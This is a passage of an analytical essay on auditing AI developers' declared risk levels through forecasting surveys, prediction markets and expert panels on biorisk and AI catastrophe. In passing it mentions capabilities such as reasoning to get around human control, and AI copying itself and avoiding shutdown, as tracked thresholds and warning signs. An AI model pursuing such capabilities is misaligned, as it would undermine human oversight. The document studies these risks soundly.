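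No AI catastrophe has occurred, and with yearly risks of around 1% or less, it would take centuries to tell a good rater from a bad one. Nobody can calculate an accuracy ratio without at least one "default", and raters have little reason to fear for their reputations if they don't expect to be found out. The evidence that rival raters improve one another comes from credit rating, where mistakes eventually become public.

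The Gujarat method does not require waiting for harm. The engineering colleges measured what came out of the chimneys and drains and did not need to count the people it made ill. Inspectors could likewise repeat a random sample of a developer's capability tests or check whether its safeguards are switched on. An unannounced check of contractors' conversations would have found that Anthropic's weapons filters were off, without anyone estimating the probability of an attack.

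## Forecasts of the levels developers would declare

Several hundred people have tried to predict the risk levels that AI developers would declare. Most did so in one survey about OpenAI at the end of 2024, and much smaller groups have used public platforms to forecast declarations by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is the most direct evidence on whether outsiders can anticipate these levels, but there is little of it.

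### The AI 2025 survey

In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe a survey that drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They publicised it on Twitter, through a mailing list and among people they knew. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analysed the results. About 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If anything, one would expect this group to predict that a company would report a dangerous model sooner than it actually would.

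Four questions concerned OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework of 2023, under which OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas. For each area, respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a model whose rating before safeguards was one level above that of o1-preview. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last column gives the Brier score of the median forecast, where lower is better.

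| Area | Change in rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| CBRN | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | – |

The average over the three settled questions is 0.26. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

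Three questions are too few to show much, though. Even if each median had been exactly the right probability, the expected average score would have been about 0.23, because forecasts this close to 50% never score very well. If the three events were independent, the chance of all of them happening was 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65, or about 12%. So a well-calibrated group could have got this result with only moderately bad luck.

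The events weren't independent either, since OpenAI was rating related models by the same procedure. It announced o3 while the survey was still open. The *o3-mini System Card* then gave a smaller relative a medium rating for autonomy. On 25 February, OpenAI published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which gave a medium cybersecurity rating to a research agent built on an early version of o3. Two of the three answers therefore came from closely related models within about five weeks of the survey's close.

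The organisers' decision on the CBRN question determined whether the crowd did better or worse than a coin-flipper. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the 2023 framework. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they would resolve both the CBRN and persuasion questions as "ambiguous", because OpenAI now tracked CBRN differently and had stopped tracking persuasion. In the final results they voided persuasion but counted CBRN as a yes. This is defensible, because the new biological threshold is similar to the old one. But if they had kept to their plan, the two remaining questions would have averaged 0.14, and if they had decided that no model met the old threshold, the three would have averaged 0.12.

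According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland was in charge of those decisions and of choosing the scoring method, and therefore stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. An audit that could embarrass a company would need someone who had made no forecasts to decide the answers.

The two write-ups also give different starting levels for OpenAI's ratings. Binksmith and colleagues list o1-preview as low for CBRN and medium for cybersecurity, while Epoch AI lists the reverse. OpenAI (2024) rated the model medium for CBRN and low for cybersecurity in its system card, so Epoch AI is right. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI raised its CBRN rating from low to medium with that model. A respondent who thought CBRN started at low would have thought the rating had to rise two levels in a year to reach high, and might reasonably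 have given a lower probability. The questions named the right target levels, so the mistake may have affected only the write-up.

### Better forecasts of test scores

The same respondents forecast scores more accurately on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where 1 is the level of an expert's reference solution, the median forecast for the best score of 2025 was 1.1, and the actual score was 1.13. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks (forecast 88%, result 80.9%), and too low for OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs (forecast 60%, result 72.6%). The largest error was on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where respondents expected 62% and the best model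 scored 82%.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, close to the 80% that good calibration would produce. For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% of the ranges contained the true figure of $30.4 billion, and the median forecast was about half that, at $16 billion.

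Benchmark scores are easier to forecast than risk levels because forecasters can extend a trend in past scores and don't have to guess how a committee will interpret a word like "meaningful". A score forecast also gets credit for being close, whereas a company either declares a level or doesn't. But the overall median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck, because it combined one group's forecasts that were too low with another's that were too high. According to Epoch AI, the median among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it.

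Other forecasters have done worse on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming problems. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

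### Why the biological forecast was too low

OpenAI's old framework gave a model a high CBRN rating if it could either enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat or improve on existing help so much that anyone with basic training could create a CBRN weapon. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to help create new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also doubted that models would give novices much help, which Epoch AI considers their main mistake. It thinks GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition. Forecasters in a separate study also underestimated how well models would do on a virology test, which supports this reading.

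The forecasters had some reason for their doubts. In the o1-preview system card, OpenAI had concluded that its models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts to make one, because that takes hands-on laboratory skill. The LessWrong post on OpenAI's CBRN tests argued that the tests did not settle whether the models could help novices. Five weeks after the survey closed, OpenAI warned that models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices", as quoted by Binksmith and colleagues. In April, it nevertheless reported in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* that neither model had reached the high level in any category.

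GPT-5 followed in August, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. *AI and Biological Risk*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, quotes the company's explanation that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The respondents had to forecast both what OpenAI's models would be able to do and how the company would classify them when its tests were inconclusive.

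An invented example shows how much the company's caution can matter. Suppose a respondent thought there was a 25% chance that a model would clearly reach the level in 2025, a 25% chance that the tests would be inconclusive, and a 50% chance that it would clearly fall short. If she expected OpenAI to declare the level in one inconclusive case out of five, her forecast should have been

0.25 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 30%.

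If she expected OpenAI to declare the level in every inconclusive case, her forecast should have been 50%. Her view of the models is the same either way, so we can't infer from a median of 30% how capable the respondents thought the models would be.

Some evidence suggests that respondents misjudged how willing companies are to report bad news. Many of the few dozen people who explained their forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test, expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because they would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI suspects that the same assumption lowered the CBRN forecasts a little, but points out that it should have lowered the cybersecurity and autonomy forecasts too. If respondents had also forecast the result of an outside group's test with novices, the organisers could have separated doubts about the model's abilities from doubts about the company's willingness to report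 them.

The direction of the error is awkward for an audit, because someone who used the 30% forecast to check OpenAI's declaration would have suspected the company of exaggerating the risk. OpenAI might then have replied, truthfully, that it had never said the model was over the threshold.

The copies of the survey question that ran on forecasting platforms don't give a clearer picture of opinion. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) showed 40% when it had nine forecasters, whose estimates ranged from 25% to 65%. At another time Metaculus showed 10%. *AI and Biological Risk* listed a platform price of 65% after the release of GPT-5. OpenAI was already applying its High safeguards by then, so some traders must have doubted that a precaution would count as a yes. The Metaculus copy of the cybersecurity question had eight forecasters and resolved yes.

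### Whether Claude Opus 4 counted as ASL-3

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4, but said it had "not yet determined" whether the model had definitively passed the threshold that required them. This was the company's first precautionary declaration, and it caused an open disagreement about how to settle a forecasting question.

Part of the confusion arose because the meaning of ASL-3 had changed. In Anthropic's original 2023 policy, it referred to systems that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. By 2025 the company was using the term for a set of safeguards and had separate names for the capability thresholds, such as CBRN-3 for the lower biological threshold. Anthropic had switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for a model without deciding what that model could do.

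Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* used the 2023 definition and ran to the end of 2025. For a yes resolution, Anthropic had to assert "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" that one of its systems was ASL-3. The market's probability was 59% when it had 20 traders, 72% at 27, and 89% at 36. After the release of Claude Opus 4, the market's creator said they would resolve it yes the next morning unless anyone objected. A trader objected, quoting Anthropic's sentence about not having determined the matter. The creator agreed that this was hedging and decided to wait for a final determination.

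By the time *AI and Biological Risk* appeared, after GPT-5's release in August, the market price had fallen to 37%. Claude Opus 4 had by then been on sale for months with its ASL-3 safeguards running. A forecaster who had said 89% would get a Brier score of 0.01 if the market's creator chose yes and 0.79 if the creator chose no, so the score depended far more on how the creator read one sentence than on what the forecaster knew about the model.

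Other Manifold markets on the same subject had different rules and closed differently:

- Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, with 60 traders, also quoted the 2023 definition, but it did not demand an announcement without hedging. It resolved yes on 23 May, the day after Claude Opus 4 came out.
- Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?*, with 12 traders, asked when the first such model had finished training. Any credible research institution could make the disclosure, and a one-week poll would settle disagreements about credibility. It closed on 24 November with the answer "Other", meaning none of the listed quarters up to early 2025.
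- Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies*, with 13 traders, required a clear disclosure that Anthropic had found a model to qualify. A precautionary declaration doesn't obviously meet that rule.

Someone looking for "the forecast on ASL-3" could therefore have found several answers, each reasonable given how its question was worded. The simplest fix is to ask separately whether the company will apply the safeguards and whether it will state that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without stating that the model had crossed the threshold.

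Tying a question to the company's own test result also has a drawback, because a flaw in the test can determine the answer. In a trial of planning and acquiring a biological weapon, people helped by Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it. Anthropic had set its threshold for significant risk at five times. *AI and Biological Risk* relays an objection from Epoch AI that the unaided group already scored 25%, so five times as well would be 125%. Unless scores could go above 100%, no model could have reached the threshold, and a forecaster who worked this out could safely have predicted "no" without considering the model.

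### Questions with one or two forecasters

In the summer of 2025, the Risk Threshold Forecasting community opened Metaculus questions about when each company would first report a given level. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) covered two research thresholds. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could cause "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective scale. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) covered CBRN-4, the higher biological threshold.

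Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) covered self-improvement, and matching Metaculus questions were posted for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity. Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) covered machine-learning research, and a companion question covered instrumental reasoning, meaning reasoning that a model could use to get around human control. The table gives the number of forecasters and the estimated dates.

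| Developer and area | Forecasters | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | 1 | April 2026 | August 2027 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | 1 | April 2026 | April 2027 |
| OpenAI, self-improvement | 42 | April 2029 | October 2032 |
| Anthropic, AI research | 2 | August 2027 | February 2028 |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | 3 | – | October 2027 |
| Google, machine-learning research | 6 | February 2029 (two thresholds) | – |
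| Google, instrumental reasoning | 1 | June 2026 | August 2027 |

Apart from the question on OpenAI's self-improvement levels, these forecasts are the opinions of a handful of people, and a "community" estimate from one forecaster is just that person's guess. Still, in two cases, as in the 2025 survey, OpenAI made a declaration sooner than forecasters expected. It treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, and a year later it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, each about eight months before the forecast date in the table. Both declarations were precautionary, so there is the same dispute as before over whether they count as reports that a model "achieved" the level.

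Prices in very small markets can also be incoherent. Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, which had five traders, gave a 50% chance that Anthropic would reach that level before the first half of 2028 and a 48% chance that it would do so before the second half. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because it covers the same period plus six more months. In a busy market, a trader would have corrected the error for a profit.

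Manifold and Metaculus also differ on when an OpenAI model will reach the High level for self-improvement, although Manifold copied the question from Metaculus. The 42 Metaculus forecasters expected this around April 2029. On Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, three traders gave it a 46% chance of happening before 2028 and a 59% chance before July 2028, which implies a date about a year earlier. An auditor would have to choose between the two forecasts, and neither platform yet had a track record on such declarations to justify the choice.

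The best-scoring forecast on these platforms is also the least informative. Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher*, which had a deadline of the end of 2025, stood at 7% with 13 traders, after an earlier Manifold price of 6% with nine. Anthropic made no such announcement that year, so the 7% forecast has a Brier score of 0.005. But the question used the definition from 2023, when Anthropic had written that it had not yet defined ASL-4, so it took little insight to predict that the company wouldn't announce, without hedging, that it had reached that level.

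People bet on AI when the subject interests them. The Information reported that bets on the release of OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week. The 13 traders in the ASL-4 market had traded a total of 321 units of play money. A release date is easy to understand and arrives soon, while a question about a risk level requires traders to read a policy, follow its revisions and guess how someone will interpret a footnote, for almost no reward. Organisers of an audit would therefore probably have to pay forecasters.

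### Thresholds that changed while questions were open

The Metaculus question about AI R&D-4 opened on 2 July 2025 and will stay open until 2041, but Anthropic dropped the threshold when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version also ended the system of safety levels that escalated as models grew more capable, leaving only an appendix called "Notes on ASLs". Williams and Freund recount that, under the first policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

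The two people who had forecast AI R&D-4 on Metaculus expected Anthropic to declare in August 2027 that a model had reached it. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out research automation was becoming difficult, which suggests that the threshold may have been much closer. Anthropic no longer declares whether a model has reached AI R&D-4, so nobody can check this against its declarations.

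Anthropic kept revising the policy after that. *Version 3.1* (2026) followed on 2 April and *Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July, so the company went through four revisions in less than five months. All three texts have the same main parts, with recommendations for the whole industry first, then a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. But forecasters who answered in 2025 were using definitions that differ from those in the July text:

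| Threshold in the 2025 questions | Closest match in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| CBRN-4: substantially helps a moderately resourced state weapons programme that already has experts | Replaces the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need for a new weapon |
| AI R&D-4: fully automates an entry-level remote researcher's work | None |
| AI R&D-5: causes dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective scale | Replaces all Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or has plausibly doubled the pace of progress |

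The new AI research threshold is clearer than the old one because it replaces "dramatic acceleration" with a doubling, against which an estimate's error can be measured. But changing the thresholds makes the 2025 forecasts hard to score. For example, a model might greatly help a state programme without replacing its specialists, which would meet the old biological threshold but not the new one.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, describes the new policy as giving up on hard commitments and relying on arguments that Anthropic finds reasonable. It also credits the company for admitting this instead of quietly breaking its promises later. The change removes events that forecasters could have predicted, such as whether Anthropic will pause if its safeguards aren't ready. They would instead have to predict whether Anthropic will make a reasonable argument, and the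 answer to that depends on who is asked.

Many phrases in these policies were already too vague to use in a forecasting question that a stranger could resolve. "Significantly help" and "substantially uplift" are not defined by a number, and two competent judges could disagree about either. *Long list of AI questions*, a catalogue of possible forecasting questions about AI, separates questions that suit a tournament from those that nobody could resolve with reasonable effort, and describes the line between them as fairly arbitrary. It phrases many questions as predictions of what a resolution council would decide.

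Organisers need to decide in advance what happens if a company removes a threshold. The Manifold market on Anthropic claiming ASL-3 becomes void a year after Anthropic adopts a policy that would prevent it from disclosing the information. This rule would not apply if Anthropic kept disclosing information but stopped using the category. The organisers of the 2025 survey had to improvise because two categories had been altered. They voided one and translated the other.

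Voiding a question when the company rewrites its threshold can distort the record, even though it seems fair. Suppose models will cross four of ten thresholds in the next year, but the company rewrites three of those four before the deadline because they have become inconvenient. Seven questions remain, with one crossing among them. A forecaster who correctly said 40% for all ten now scores 0.19, while one who said 14% gets a better score of 0.12, although she badly underestimated how many thresholds models would cross. The same thing happens if the company rewrites the thresholds honestly because models have outgrown them.

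A better rule would copy the original threshold into the question and, if the company's policy changes, let a named panel judge whether the threshold has been met. The question could then be resolved even after a change like OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework in April 2025. But the panel would still need test results, and a company that has stopped tracking a danger may have stopped testing for it.

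### Forecasts made in 2026

The 2025 survey's organisers ran another in January 2026. AI Futures Project lists the new survey's subjects as benchmark scores, revenues, uplift (how much AI helps people do a task) and public opinion. The list does not include developers' risk levels.

Forecasts of Anthropic's safety levels have continued despite the new policy. Some time after the August 2026 risk report, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, put the chance at 78% in *Anthropic ASL-4 determination by May 2027*. It gave substantial weight to Anthropic's schedule of risk reports, which leaves Anthropic at least one more opportunity before the deadline to document qualifying safeguards. The five traders on Manifold had earlier put the chance of ASL-4 at 20% before 2027 and 35% before July 2027.

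Some of the gap may reflect a change of opinion about Anthropic's models, but the forecasts also use different criteria. FutureSearch counts the activation of the right safeguards as a qualifying event, while the Manifold question depends on what Anthropic reports about a level from its old policy. A company can activate strong safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, so the 78% is compatible with a fairly low probability that Anthropic will say a model has crossed a threshold.

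Other forecasts from 2026 ask about an outside group's measurements instead of developers' declarations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey that began on 20 April, respondents forecast METR's time horizon for software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among members of the public.

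The groups agreed much less about when a model would reach eight hours. Superforecasters expected it in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037. A developer can't void these questions by rewriting its policy, and nobody has to judge whether the developer was hedging to resolve them. The questions do depend on METR, which updated its benchmark on 8 May to include a preview of Anthropic's Mythos while people were still filling in the survey.

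## Expert panels' estimates of the risk itself

Forecasts of the risk levels that OpenAI or Anthropic will declare can be accurate even if the declared levels are wrong. Several research groups have instead asked panels to estimate the probability of the harm itself, such as an epidemic or a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. But catastrophes are too rare to show within a lifetime which panel is right, so the only way to check the panels is to see how accurately the same people, or people like them, answer easier questions.

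### The 2025 biorisk study

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

The participants then considered 13 results that language models might achieve in tests in early 2026, and estimated the risk again assuming each one occurred. One was AI matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. In that case the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the original figure. Several other results raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

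The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also estimates the effect of countermeasures. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their best models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's refusals), and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate is for all these measures together, so it doesn't show how much a developer's own safeguards would contribute.

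Oddly, the experts thought an AI model's high score on a test of virology knowledge (median risk estimate 1.5%) was at least as alarming as half of non-experts being able to make influenza (1.25%). They may have reasoned that a model this good at virology would also help trained scientists, or would be dangerous in ways the test didn't measure. They may also have picked a number around 1% for anything that sounded serious. The difference between the two medians is too small to show which explanation is right.

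### A result expected after 2030

Participants also forecast when models would reach each level of performance, which gave the researchers a way to check their accuracy. The median participant expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. The researchers and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched the team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also reached a second level on the list, strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

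The two risk figures suggest how unlikely the participants thought an early match was. Let p be the probability that AI would match the team by early 2026, and x the risk of an epidemic if it didn't. For a consistent forecaster,

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × x.

Since x can't be negative, p can't be more than 0.3/1.5, or 20%. If x was 0.2%, p was about 8%. Group medians don't have to be consistent with each other the way one person's estimates do, but these values of p agree with the dates the participants gave.

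The panel's forecast of when models would match the virologists was more than five years too late. Its conditional forecast was potentially more useful, because it recorded in advance how the experts thought such a result would change the risk. Once o3 had matched the virologists, a reader could raise the panel's risk estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% without waiting for another survey.

A later survey suggests that experts don't revise their views so mechanically. Some months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) about nearly the same event in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, which should have made the event slightly more likely. The median forecast was again 0.3%. The sample was different from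 the earlier one, and some forecasters may not have known about the virology result. But if the earlier conditional forecasts had been a good guide to how opinion would change, the median should have been closer to 1.5%.

Developers still use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places its model among the highest performers on the virology questions that don't require images. But matching the virologists is no longer a useful warning sign, because models have been able to do it for a year and a half.

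### Novices in a laboratory

The later survey was mainly meant to predict the result of an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They chose 77 people at random to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers.

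Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable benefit (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates was 0.24 to 2.62). People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but this estimate was also compatible with no benefit.

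The benefit was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI averaged 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 5.1% for novices with only the internet. A model can therefore greatly raise a beginner's test score without making the beginner much better at laboratory work, which is what a developer's biological threshold is mostly about.

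The table shows the median forecasts of how many people would complete the core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and made the worst forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. The groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant, although the superforecasters did best in most of Parry and colleagues' resampling checks.

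The two surveyed groups were wrong in opposite directions. The first expected models to take years longer than they did to match virologists on a test, and the second expected models to help beginners in the laboratory much more than they did. An auditor who adjusted every panel's estimate upwards on the assumption that experts underestimate AI would have made the second error worse.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates were also closer together than in the first round, when the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%. But the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

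If someone repeated the trial with newer models, and 25% of the people with AI succeeded but only 5% of the others did, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the people with AI would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one. These forecasts can be scored by repeating the trial, unlike the forecasts of outbreak risk.

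### From a test result to a yearly risk

The experts in these surveys could reach 0.3% or 1.5% by any route they liked. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, instead built a model whose steps a critic can dispute one at a time. It covers one pathway, an epidemic started deliberately by a lone attacker or very small group. For each of three groups of people, it multiplies

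number of people × share able to make a virus × share not stopped × share who would try that year × chance that an attack starts an epidemic,

and adds the results. A sixth number, the deaths per epidemic, turns the probability into expected deaths.

About 150,000 people have doctorates in laboratory biology. Righetti assumes that 20% of them could make a virus, 67% of those would avoid being stopped, 0.3 per million would try in a given year, and 20% of attempts would start an epidemic. That comes to about a 0.12% chance of an epidemic each year. The other two groups, science graduates and everyone else, bring the total to roughly 0.15%.

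Righetti then supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus from 1% to 11% and also helps attackers plan. The total rises to about 1% a year, and most of it now comes from the 20 million graduates. The increase would cause 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage at the $8.75 million per life that US officials use. Righetti notes that this reaches the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's framework. He leaves out the effect of new safeguards because he wants to show what they would be worth.

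This is the closest so far to a method for auditing a developer's biological rating. A randomised trial measures the change in ability, and the model converts that change into a risk estimate that anyone can compare with the developer's statement. The trial by Hong and colleagues used different tasks from those Righetti specified, but its results give no sign that the AI models of mid-2025 came close to his ten-point increase.

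A trial can measure only one of the numbers in Righetti's estimate. He assumed that more people would try if AI made success more likely, so he doubled the rate of attempts for graduates and for everyone else. Without that assumption, his central values give about 0.7% a year instead of 1%, and no experiment could show which is right. His 90% range for the 1% figure runs from 0.15% to 13%.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and estimated the risk themselves. Their medians were 0.1% a year without the AI help and 0.6% with it. They had already read Righetti's estimates in his draft, which weakens the support their numbers give his. Although the medians agree, the reviewers disagreed so much on some inputs that one reviewer's whole range lay above another's.

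### Predicting AI progress and predicting catastrophe

If people who forecast AI accurately also agreed about the risk of catastrophe, we would have a reason to trust their views on both. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose early results appear in the discussion of scoring, was large enough to test whether they did.

Its participants underestimated AI progress on the three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, subject experts had given the Olympiad result an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across all four AI results, the experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcome and the superforecasters 9.7%.

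The participants expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Overall, the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, although the group's median was considerably more accurate than the typical individual.

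The superforecasters tended to expect little change. This may explain why they did worst on AI progress in this tournament, where AI improved quickly at mathematics, and best on the laboratory trial, where novices with AI did no better than those without it. A panel's record on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of long-run risk, so excluding the least accurate participants would not have consistently raised or lowered the tournament's estimates of catastrophe. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and may be more revealing.

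Long discussion didn't settle the disagreement about long-run risk either. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an eight-week project in 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would narrow the gap between the groups, but one of the best was expected to close only about 5% of it.

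Another of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would change their minds after a real demonstration. So the two sides agreed that outside testing mattered, even though their estimates of the risk differed more than a hundredfold.

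### Two panels, under 1% and over 20%

In 2026, two expert panels published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe that seem impossible to reconcile. The first, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, consists of 339 chosen experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the panel's May and June 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid.

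The second is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. Even with cost-effective countermeasures, the experts put every risk at 5% or more.

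| | Longitudinal panel | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation |
| Deadline | 2030 | Late 2030 |
| Answer reported | Median | Mean |
| Who answered | A standing panel of chosen experts | Specialists, some self-nominated, on their own fields |

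The definitions probably explain most of the gap. A tenth of humanity is over 800 million people, about 800 times the Delphi study's death threshold. Suppose the chance of a disaster that kills more than n people falls in proportion to 1/√n. A 10% chance of more than a million deaths then implies a 0.35% chance of more than 800 million. If the chance falls in proportion to 1/n instead, the implied chance is about 0.01%. Both rules are hypothetical, but the longitudinal panel's 0.08% lies between the two results, so someone could accept both panels' numbers without contradiction.

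In the Delphi study, a catastrophe also doesn't have to kill anyone. A loss of $100 billion or the collapse of democracy around the world is enough. An expert might have counted fraud that adds up to $100 billion over several years, since Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025 alone. The researchers used a financial threshold of $10 billion in pilot tests, but raised it because some risks were already causing more damage than that every year.

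On one question, the longitudinal panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, in the same range as the Delphi figures. The comparison is rough, because the calculation multiplies medians and 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. Still, the two panels may disagree much less about AI than about which disasters count as catastrophes.

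Selection may explain some of what is left. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and people often specialise in the dangers that concern them most. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues chose them for their knowledge of AI risks, not for a record of accurate forecasting.

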